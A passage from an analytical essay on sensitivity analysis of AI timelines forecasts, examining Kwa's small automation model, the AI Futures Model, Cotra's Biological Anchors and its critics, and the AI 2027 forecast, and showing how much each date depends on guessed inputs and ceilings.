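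In the simplest version, the modeller sets every input to its central value and records the date the model gives. The modeller then changes one input to the low end of its plausible range, then to the high end, and records both dates. After resetting that input, the modeller repeats the process for each of the others. Finally, the modeller ranks the inputs by how far each one moved the date. In the toy model, using the alternative values considered earlier moved the date by 21 months for the doubling time, 6 months for the ability needed and 4 months for present ability.

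Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose full coding automation arrives in 2030 unless chip supply and algorithmic progress both slow down, in which case it arrives in 2040. A modeller who starts from the case where neither slows, then slows each one separately, will see no change either time. Both inputs will look irrelevant, although slowing both delays automation by ten years.

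In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) gave a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) repeated it in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. Each combination of inputs is a point in a cube, with the central values in the middle. Changing one input at a time only tests points within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, so it never reaches the corners. With three inputs the sphere fills about half the cube, and with ten it fills a quarter of one per cent. By the same formula, it would fill about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the cube for a model with 33 inputs.

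Changing one input at a time is enough if each input just adds its own number of months to the date, because the effect of changing several together is then the sum of their separate effects. But few models are that simple. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third changed one input at a time, while fewer than one in ten had a model that was clearly linear. They add that changing many inputs together nearly always reveals errors in the model.

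### Shares of the variance

A Monte Carlo simulation does reach the corners, because it draws all the inputs at random. The modeller can then split the variance of the resulting dates among the inputs. The first-order index of an input is

S_i = Var(E[Y|X_i]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the date and X_i is the input. To calculate it, the modeller fixes X_i at one value, runs the model many times with the other inputs varying, and takes the average date, which is E[Y|X_i]. Repeating this for other values of X_i, drawn from its distribution, gives a set of averages. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the variance of the date when everything varies. It equals the fraction of the variance that the forecaster can expect to remove by learning the input's true value.

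Suppose the date is the sum of two independent inputs with standard deviations of 4 years and 1 year. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so the first input's share of the total variance is 16 times the second's, or 94%, although its standard deviation is only four times as large. Learning the first input's value would cut the standard deviation of the date from 4.1 years to 1, while learning the second's would cut it only to 4.0.

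When inputs simply add up, their shares sum to 100%. When they interact, the first-order shares sum to less. In the example with chips and algorithms, if each has an independent even chance of slowing down, each has a first-order index of one third, and the last third belongs to the combination. The total-effect index counts an input's interactions too:

S_Ti = E[Var(Y|all inputs except X_i)] / Var(Y)

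The total-effect index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew everything except X_i. It is two thirds for both chips and algorithms, and the two add up to more than 100% because each includes the shared third. A modeller who wants to simplify should look at this index, because an input with a low first-order index can still matter. An input has no real influence only if its total-effect index is close to zero, as *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains.

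The toy model shows how much these shares depend on the ranges someone chose. Present ability stays at 27 hours, and the ability needed keeps its earlier 80% range of one working month to twelve working years. If the doubling time has a standard deviation of half a month, the ability needed accounts for 90% of the variance in the date. If the standard deviation is 1.7 months, which puts the older pace of 7 months two standard deviations from the central value, the doubling time accounts for 47% of the variance, the ability needed for 43%, and their interaction for 10%. The doubling time now ranks first, although the equation and the central values are unchanged.

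Input ranges that reflect modellers' full uncertainty can also make the forecast embarrassingly wide. Saltelli and colleagues warn that this may tempt modellers to "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs until the output looks more useful. Readers should therefore ask modellers to justify the width of each range as well as its centre.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

The simpler model that METR published in February 2026, with its 2032 median for 99% automation of AI research, is the work of Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who found the AI Futures Model very complex and spent about 15 hours building and writing up a smaller one. It has two equations:

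S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI algorithms, and S′ is how fast it improves. L is human labour, C is computation, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI does half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computation help, and β sets how much harder further improvement becomes as algorithms get better. In the second equation, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. The equations form a loop because automation speeds up algorithmic progress, which in turn increases automation.

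The note calls its input values "basically educated guesses". It uses ranges of 25% to 50% for f in January 2026, 0.3 to 1 for β, and 1.5 to 4.2 for 1/v.

Kwa then fixed each parameter at a series of values, drew the others at random, and plotted the median date. This follows the same logic as the first-order index, with medians in place of averages. The two inputs that mattered most were β and v, and the equations show why. If research effort grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency ends up growing at that rate divided by β, so raising β from 0.3 to 1 cuts the long-run pace by 70%. The effect of v is easiest to see in the effective compute that automation requires, here starting from 37.5% automation, the middle of the note's range:

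| 1/v | Growth in effective compute to go from 50% to 73% automation | Growth to go from 37.5% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 2,100 times |
| 2.85 | 17 times | 2.1 million times |
| 4.2 | 67 times | 2.1 billion times |

Present automation matters far less. With 1/v at 2.85, starting from 25% instead of 50% multiplies the effective compute needed by only 23.

Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β. The note's figures suggest that slow automation alone is enough, because any value of 1/v above 3.6 puts the median in 2036 or later even when β varies. If the note's triangular distribution for 1/v peaks in the middle of its range, there is about a 10% chance that 1/v is above 3.6.

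### One parameter and 21 years

Kwa built a new model partly because one parameter in the larger model, d, can by itself move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling gets. The 2049 date comes from plain exponential growth (d = 1), which isn't an extreme setting, and the model also allows higher values that delay the date further.

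The size of the swing depends on the other inputs, however. Kokotajlo made the same change to his own version, as he reports in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and plain exponential growth moved the date by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, it gave 2030. Part of the reason is probably the horizon that an Automated Coder requires. Lifland's median was 125 working years, while Kokotajlo was then using three. The toy model, starting from 27 hours and a first doubling time of 3.6 months, shows how the two inputs interact:

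| Horizon required | Wait with constant doubling time | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 28 months | 20 months | 8 months |
| 125 working years | 47 months | 27 months | 20 months |

The choice of curve matters more than twice as much for someone with Lifland's requirement. The value of 21 years for d therefore applies only to one group of settings, and a forecaster who thinks the requirement is low has less reason to worry about the choice of curve.

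Even so, if changing one poorly measured parameter can move a model's forecast by two decades, the model gives little support to any single date. It does show what the date depends on, which few people would have guessed from a forecast of "around 2030". Kwa responded by removing the time horizon and linking effective compute directly to automation, which researchers can estimate by measuring how AI affects people's work. According to the note, such measurements could narrow the forecast much more than better guesses about d.

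The forecast had already narrowed before the new measurements existed. A commenter objected that removing an uncertain parameter does not improve a model if the uncertainty is real. One of the AI Futures Model's developers thought the small model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040. Kwa accepted that the inputs were guesses and that an all-things-considered view should be less certain, but saw no reason to widen the model's ranges artificially to match.

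On this point, I think the critics are right about the forecast and Kwa is right about the research. The parameter d addressed whether later progress will be easier or harder than earlier progress. The small model fixes the answer through its logistic curve, whose v stays constant from 25% automation to 99%. No parameter varies that assumption, so the simulation cannot reflect uncertainty about it. I would also expect a smaller model to give a narrower range. *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, 2022) describes the general pattern.

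### Why the two models agree

Kwa's model leaves out the time horizon, full automation and any separate measure of research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. It still gives a date in the early 2030s, close to the larger model's. Kwa takes this as a sign that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust. If the date had depended heavily on the missing parts, removing them should have changed it.

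But some of the changes have opposite effects. Ruling out full automation makes the date later, as does assuming that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. Kwa's equation for research effort makes the date earlier, because a shortage of computation slows research less than in the larger model. The close agreement may be partly due to these changes cancelling out.

The two models also use the same type of equation for algorithmic progress and a logistic curve for automation, and Kwa's path for computation after 2030 approximates the larger model's. If one of these shared parts is wrong, both dates are wrong in the same direction.

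Replacing the parts that the models share can show whether those parts decide the answer. A commenter on the note tried two such changes. Making computation a tighter bottleneck, which many economists would expect to be crucial, delayed 99% automation by perhaps two years. The commenter then switched off algorithmic progress, and the model still reached 99% by 2045. With every input at the middle of its range, the equations give about 2050 for that case. Either way, growth in computation and the logistic curve are enough to bring nearly full automation within 25 years without any algorithmic progress. The agreement between the models is therefore decent evidence that many of the larger model's details don't matter much, but it doesn't test whether the curve or the path for computation is right.

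### Inputs that never move

The path for computation doesn't appear in Kwa's ranking, because it is the same in every run. Computation grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly, and human labour doubles every year until 2029. An input held fixed has an index of zero, however important it is. Biological Anchors and AI 2027 also held influential inputs fixed.

A later analysis by Kwa gives a very clear example. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimated how much this raised a researcher's total output, assuming that AI helped only with coding. In the simplest version,

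uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

With a share of 50%, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa then varied how well coding can substitute for other research work, from poorly to almost perfectly, and the uplift stayed between 2.56 and 3.07. The range was this narrow partly because the share stayed at 50% throughout. In the simplest version, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 70% gives 4.3. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the share and writes that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

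Even the robust part of the result is partly luck. Kwa shows that substitutability has almost no effect when code output has risen by a factor near e², or 7.4, and the reported increase happened to be a factor of 8. At 8 times the code, the uplift varies only from 2.75 to 2.91 over the middle of the range of substitutability Kwa tested. At 20 times the code, the same formulas give anything from 3.4 to 6.0. An input that hardly matters this year can become one of the most important as the data change, so a modeller has to repeat the analysis with each update.

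A factor missing from the equations has no index, and its absence can distort the indices of the other factors. In the example with chips and algorithms, a modeller who assumed that algorithmic progress never slows would find that chip supply has no effect on the date. Kwa's model has no term for training data or for AI's effect on the wider economy. If either interacts with computation, the model's ranking of computation could be wrong too.

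### Deciding what to measure

The ranking of inputs is useful even to a reader who doubts the 2032 date. If computation grew much more slowly than Kwa assumed, the date would be later, but it would still depend heavily on v, the rate at which automation rises with effective compute. Measuring v would therefore help both someone who expects 2032 and someone who expects 2050.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the present level of uplift a "particularly tractable empirical crux", and its author expects to shorten their timelines substantially if uplift turns out to be much higher than they think. This is consistent with Kwa's finding that present automation has only a modest effect once there are measurements from different years, because comparing them shows how fast automation is changing as well as its level.

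The AI Futures Model's developers first listed an uplift of 1.6 for the start of 2026, then corrected it to 1.8. In Kwa's model, uplift equals 1/(1 − f), so these figures mean 37.5% and 44% automation. Suppose automation was 20% a year earlier and effective compute grew 13-fold in between (the note's 2.6-fold growth in computation times its fivefold growth in efficiency). The first figure then implies a 1/v of 2.9 and the second a 1/v of 2.2. The correction lowers the effective compute needed for 99% automation from 3.1 million times the January 2026 level to 41,000 times. At 13-fold growth a year, this small correction brings the date of 99% automation forward by 20 months.

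Settling differences of that size will take accurate measurements. One approach Kwa suggested is to study transcripts of people using coding agents. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks would have taken a person. In a check on only 34 samples, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of human ones. Random errors of that size would mostly average out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias would not, and a bias of only about 12% could make an uplift of 1.6 look like 1.8.

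## Biological Anchors: weights, horizon length and algorithmic progress

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI model, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Researchers have since measured some of the things it assumed. Its median of about 2050 now looks too late to most people who forecast AI. The error could have come from Cotra's guesses, her data or the structure of the model, and a rough rebuild of the model helps to separate the three.

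### From a brain to a training run

Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the AI performs per subjective second, which is the time the AI takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the size of the neural network, counted in adjustable numbers, and K × P^α is the number of data points a network of that size needs. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed for each data point. H is about a second for a model that learns to predict the next word, because it gets a training signal after every word. H might be years for a model that learns to run companies, because the results of a decision can take that long to appear.

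The human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second. Cotra assumed that AI would need ten times as many, so F is 10¹⁶. The proportions of existing networks suggested a P of about 3 × 10¹⁴, which is thousands of times larger than GPT-3, and existing training runs suggested a K of 1,700 and an α of 0.8. Such a network needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. If each one takes a subjective year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, the training takes about 2 × 10³⁸ operations. Cotra drew the inputs from distributions and got a median of 10³⁸. (The central values fit less well at short horizons, where they give about 20 times her median.)

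Because H multiplies everything else, a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times the computation. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. Her argument for long horizons assumes that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do. DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while human professionals train for a few years. Evolution produced people's ability to learn by selecting among animals over generations that lasted months or years, and a developer might need a trial of similar length to tell which of two models learns better. Shorter horizons may be enough, though, because human raters can reward individual steps long before the final result is known, developers can break long reasoning into short pieces, and skills learned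 on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

She also tried a formula for training that mixes tasks of different lengths. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody had a good estimate of q, so the formula mainly showed how uncertain the effective horizon was.

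Cotra therefore used three ranges for the horizon and added three other anchors:

- The lifetime anchor counts the operations a brain performs in its first 32 years, about 10²⁴. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, since AI learns less efficiently than children. She then cut off the lowest values, because companies would already have trained a transformative model if it were that cheap, and this raised the median to 10²⁸.
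- The genome anchor replaces the size of the network with the 750 million bytes of the human genome and assumes a horizon of years.
- The evolution anchor counts the operations in all nervous systems since the first neurons, treating the average ancestor as a nematode worm. That is 10²⁵ operations per second for 10¹⁶ seconds.

| Anchor | Median computation with 2020 methods | Weight | Affordable in |
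|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2027 |
| Short horizon (median 32 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% | 2035 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2042 |
| Medium horizon (median 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2043 |
| Long horizon (median 1 year) | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2062 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2077 |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | not this century |

Cotra chose the weights purely by judgement. She put 80% on the long-horizon anchor's compute being enough, and 90% on the evolution anchor's. She had already set weights for the four anchors that need the least compute, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for evolution. She could see how someone else might say one third instead of 80%.

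### Turning computation into dates

The dates in the last column come from the rebuild, which uses Cotra's central trends. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a maximum improvement of a hundredfold for the anchors that need the least computation and a hundred-thousandfold for the evolution anchor.

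For the medium horizon, the calculation starts with a developer who can afford 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. Around 2040, algorithmic progress reaches its limit, a thousandfold reduction in the computation required, which leaves a requirement of 3 × 10³¹ operations. Spending reaches its limit in 2042, when the developer can afford 2 × 10³¹. Cheaper chips and a little economic growth close the remaining gap by late 2043.

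The rebuild also needs a spread for each anchor to produce probabilities. Cotra aimed for roughly five orders of magnitude either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about three. The rebuild gives a 10% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 53% before 2050 and 80% before 2100. Epoch AI summarises the published figures as about 8%, 47% and 78%. The rebuild's median is late 2047, and the published median is 2052. The rebuild runs a little early, partly because it assumes each trend continues at full speed until it hits its ceiling. It is still close enough to show which inputs mattered.

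Few of those inputs are purely measured or purely guessed:

| Input | What the data covered | What Cotra judged |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the brain | Numbers of synapses and how often they fire | How many operations a firing is worth, and AI's tenfold handicap |
| Data points needed | Existing neural networks | That the pattern holds for far larger ones |
| Horizon length | Almost nothing relevant | The ranges |
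| Weights | Nothing | All of them |
| Hardware price | Past prices, which had recently halved every 3–4 years | A return to a faster pace |
| Algorithms | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | A slower pace, and the ceilings |
| Spending | The cost of past training runs and megaprojects | $1 billion by 2025, and the 1% limit |

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the first four rows and relatively little on the trends. She wrote that algorithmic progress had received the least attention of the model's main components.

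### Do the extreme anchors cancel?

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, revisited the model in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that its strangest parts hardly affected the result because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so using only the medium horizon would give almost the same answer. In his view, the decisive error was in the model's treatment of algorithmic progress.

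The first claim holds for the median but not for early dates. Moving the other five anchors' weight to the medium horizon shifts the rebuild's median by only a year, from late 2047 to late 2046, but it cuts the chance of transformative AI before 2030 from 10% to 4%. More than half of that 10% came from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which Cotra considered less likely.

The extremes also cancel only because Cotra weighted them that way. Giving all the anchor weight to the short horizon puts the median in 2036, and giving it all to the long horizon puts it in 2065. The choice of horizon can therefore move the median by up to 29 years, and the average of the two extremes is a poor guide if one of them is right. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* summarises a 2020 review in which the economist David Roodman made a related objection, that the frameworks Cotra mixed contradict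 one another under the settings she favoured. Roodman also called the mixture pragmatic and humble, which seems fair, since she had no good way to choose between the frameworks.

Cotra published two alternative sets of inputs, which *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares with her best guess:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
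| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The median differs by 50 years between the outer columns, but even with the aggressive settings it is 2040, later than many people now expect.

Alexander had tried his own settings a few years earlier, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. He gave five anchors 20% each, dropped the genome anchor, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, and assumed slower economic growth, a slower fall in hardware prices and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But some of them moved the date later and others earlier, so the small net shift doesn't show that each one was unimportant.

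### How much the growth rate matters

Alexander's second claim relies on a 2025 review by John Crox of Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which extends Biological Anchors. Crox compared the growth that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with later estimates from Epoch AI. According to Alexander, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and hardware prices. Their largest error was on algorithms, which improved 3-fold a year rather than the 1.3-fold they had assumed.

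The figure of 3.6 is only a rough summary of Cotra's assumptions. Her settings imply roughly fivefold growth a year up to 2025, while spending catches up, and about 2.5-fold afterwards. But it is good enough to compare the effects of different errors. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ operations, and the middle of Cotra's distribution is near 10³⁵, so effective compute had to grow by twelve orders of magnitude:

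| | Growth of 3.6-fold a year | Growth of 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve orders of magnitude | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |
| Extra wait if the horizon is 1,000 times longer | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Extra wait if the horizon is 1,000,000 times longer | 10.8 years | 5.8 years |

The error in the growth rate shifts the forecast by ten years, which supports Alexander's view that growth mattered more than a thousandfold error in the horizon. But Cotra's short and long horizons differ by a factor of a million, and at her assumed growth rate that shifts the forecast slightly more than the growth error does. Alexander therefore goes too far when he says that the differences between horizons hardly register on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

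No one has shown which horizon is right. Alexander thinks METR's results rule out the short one, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and the world has not been transformed. But METR's time horizon is a different quantity from Cotra's horizon length, and a model trained on short signals may still manage long tasks, which is one of the possibilities she listed. The short-horizon anchor also requires about 10³¹ operations with 2020 algorithms, so the absence of transformative AI from smaller training runs is only weak evidence against it.

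### The ceilings

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress to 3-fold a year since 2020, while keeping Cotra's other inputs, moves the rebuild's median by less than a year and leaves it in 2047. For the medium horizon, algorithmic progress now reaches its thousandfold ceiling in 2026 instead of 2040 and then stops, but the developer still can't afford the training run until the 2040s. Faster growth in spending wouldn't move the median either, because spending would only reach its cap of 1% of GDP sooner.

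Removing the ceilings on algorithms gives Alexander the result he describes:

| Change to the rebuild | Median |
|---|---|
| None | 2047 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year, ceilings kept | 2047 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year, no ceilings | 2033 |
| The same, and computation grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025 | 2030 |

Alexander is right that algorithmic progress was the decisive error, but the error was about how far algorithms could improve as well as how fast. The ceilings on that improvement were guesses, and they get much less attention than the weights or the horizon. They also help explain why his assumption of faster algorithmic progress had so little effect in 2022, since his list of changes didn't include the ceilings.

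The rebuild can also show how much of the error came from judgement. Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The amount fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative models because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, while nobody yet had a transformative model to optimise. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the opposite direction.

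If Cotra had used the measured halving time of 16 months and no ceilings, the rebuild's median would have been 2039. Her judgements therefore account for about eight of the 14 years between 2047 and 2033. The other six or seven come from the measurement, which was accurate but covered the wrong task. Alexander explains that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy, well-worked problems such as matching AlexNet than at the frontier. Even using the measured rate would therefore have depended on a judgement that it applied to frontier systems.

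### Is it just Moore's law?

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model adds little to its assumption that Moore's law will continue, making computation cheaper for decades. If it does continue, somebody will eventually be able to afford almost any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander says he never fully understood the objection. He argues that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date from them.

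The rebuild supports Nostalgebraist on the published version. If hardware prices stop falling in 2025, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 drops from 80% to 32%. For the medium horizon, algorithms and spending both reach their limits by the early 2040s, so almost all further progress has to come from cheaper chips. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, the best chips offered more than ten times as many operations per dollar as Cotra had assumed for 2025. Correcting only this starting price brings the rebuild's median forward to 2042, a far bigger change than tripling the speed of algorithmic progress within its limits.

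With the faster algorithms and no ceilings, Moore's law hardly matters. The median is 2033 if chips keep getting cheaper and 2034 if they don't. So Nostalgebraist can claim to be right about the model that Cotra published, and Alexander about the corrected one. A criticism that Nostalgebraist made in passing turned out to be more important. He noted that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

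### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He didn't trust the anchors because a brain and an AI may use computation in completely different ways. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, and a smooth rate of algorithmic progress could not represent such discoveries. In Alexander's paraphrase, somebody will publish a biological estimate that puts AI 30 years away when it is really two years away.

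Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but events haven't yet confirmed his main reason for rejecting Cotra's approach. He argued that if existing methods would produce AI only in the 2050s, people would find new ones before then, so AI would probably come sooner. New methods haven't been necessary so far. Progress came mostly from more computation used more efficiently, as Cotra assumed in her model. Alexander counts one visible break in the trends since 2020, when developers began to let models use more computation before answering, and he doesn't consider it large enough to overturn her approach.

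Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, replied that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions the report didn't make. He agreed with many complaints about the report's weaknesses. In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended it as a way to put limits on the date rather than pinpoint it.

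As an upper limit, the model has done well so far. In 2020 it was controversial to say that transformative AI would probably arrive this century, but few forecasters who take the subject seriously would dispute it today. The evolution anchor was supposed to make the limit safe, since computation on that scale had already produced human intelligence. Cotra also thought that developers could easily beat evolution, because training AlphaStar took less computation than she estimated evolution used in one second. But *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that her total covers only the animals' brains, and that simulating the world they evolved in might take more computation than that. Jennifer Lin's 2022 review adds that nobody knows how to specify a range of possible designs that contains a transformative one and that a computer could search efficiently. If so, even as much computation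 as evolution used might not be enough to produce transformative AI.

The model was much worse as a lower limit. Its published distribution gives a 10% chance by 2031, and anyone who treated 2031 as nearly the earliest possible date would have been badly prepared for the forecasts of 2026.

### One spreadsheet, many dates

Cotra published a spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own numbers. Kokotajlo later recalled changing each input to what he thought was right and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked him why, if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, he didn't just admit that the intuition came first and the inputs followed. Kokotajlo replied that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Checking whether his intuitions changed would require a guess he wrote down before opening the spreadsheet.

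In one case the inputs clearly followed from other beliefs. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, published his own settings in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He changed the anchor weights to allow for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out, and told readers to ignore the weights and look only at the final distribution. That is a sensible way to record an opinion, and he was open about it. But because the weights also reflect his view of those risks, a reader can't learn from the distribution how the anchors affect the date.

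Kokotajlo had defended this flexibility as a strength in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's 2020 announcement. He wrote that the framework makes hardly any assumptions. Someone who thinks that data will be the bottleneck, for example, can raise the requirement and choose a different trend. This makes the framework useful for comparing disagreements, but it also means that all the evidence for a particular date, such as 2030 or 2050, has to come from the inputs.

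### Fixed values that should have been ranges

Hobbhahn also criticized the model as overconfident. Cotra gave the computation requirement a distribution more than 20 orders of magnitude wide, but she entered the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in hardware prices as single numbers, so a sensitivity analysis would have missed both. Cotra agreed in a forum comment that algorithmic progress should have a wide distribution.

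Using a range of growth rates would have improved Cotra's forecast without anyone knowing the right answer in advance, though the median would still have been well after 2030. With the same weights and spreads as before, and a starting point of 10²³ operations in 2020, steady growth of 3.6-fold a year gives an 8% chance of reaching the requirement by 2030. Growth of 10.7-fold gives 36%. If Cotra had put three quarters of her confidence in the slower rate and one quarter in the faster one, the chance for 2030 would have been 15%, nearly twice the chance from the slower rate alone. An equal split would have given 22%.

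### The corrected model and the published forecast

Alexander finds the model's history encouraging because correcting its estimate of algorithmic progress brings a 2020 forecast very close to what people believed in 2026. He cites Crox, who put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030. The rebuild of Cotra's own model also gives 2030 with the corrected growth rates. Epoch AI estimated those rates from actual training runs, so the 2030 date is better evidence than one reached by adjusting guesses.

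The corrected model's forecast of 2030 is still limited evidence. Choosing which input to correct relies on knowing how the first six years turned out, and the ceilings have to be removed as well. The forecasts that the corrected model agrees with are also partly derived from it, since Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures Model all use effective compute. And transformative AI has not arrived, so 2030 can be compared only with other forecasts. If it arrives in 2045, the original median will have been closer.

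Someone making plans in 2020 had only the uncorrected version of the model, which gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as today's typical median. If the event happens by such a date, a forecaster who gave it 30% would deserve nearly four times as much credit as one who gave it 8%, although the 8% forecast would not be refuted. The model's structure has held up better than its forecast. Cotra built it around effective compute, and forecasters could use it to turn new measurements into a new date. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. The distribution should have been wider from the start, since she had said in her notes which component she had studied least.

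## AI 2027: growth faster than exponential

Biological Anchors now looks too slow to most forecasters, but the timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 was criticized as too fast. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a Superhuman Coder, and 2027 was one of the most likely years. They gave 40–45% weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, although nobody had measured that 10%.

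AI 2027's definition of a Superhuman Coder is demanding. The company developing it must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes no war, pandemic, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption.

### Two ways to reach a date

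The time-horizon method starts from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon that METR measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for a Superhuman Coder. It then adds about four months for such an AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than the ones they have released. These are the main inputs, with 80% ranges in brackets:

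| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | the same |
| Horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Weight on constant doubling times | 45% | 50% |
| Weight on shrinking doubling times | 45% | 40% |
| Weight on growing doubling times | 10% | 10% |

The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months for 2024 onward. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, timed against the best programmers, but he raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people METR timed didn't know the code they were working on.

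In both methods, progress then speeds up as AI starts to help with AI research. In Lifland's version, AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the Superhuman Coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of all progress in the model, so at that point overall progress is 4.75 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

The gaps method, which Lifland trusted more, starts with a guess at when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench. It then adds time for each thing the benchmark leaves out, such as handling large codebases (3 months, in Lifland's estimate) or working without automatic feedback (6 months). At the 2024 pace of progress, the central estimates for these additions total about 42 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who used the same method. The resulting medians were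 2028, 2027 and 2032, respectively. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch's account of its forecast, calls the method clever and endorses it, so the five-year spread comes from the inputs.

The time-horizon method has the reverse pattern. Lifland's required horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, yet both got a median of 2027.

### Why the disagreement disappears

If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, then n doublings take

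T₀ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 10 × T₀ but never exceeds it. With a T₀ of 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months. AI therefore reaches every horizon, however long, before January 2029.

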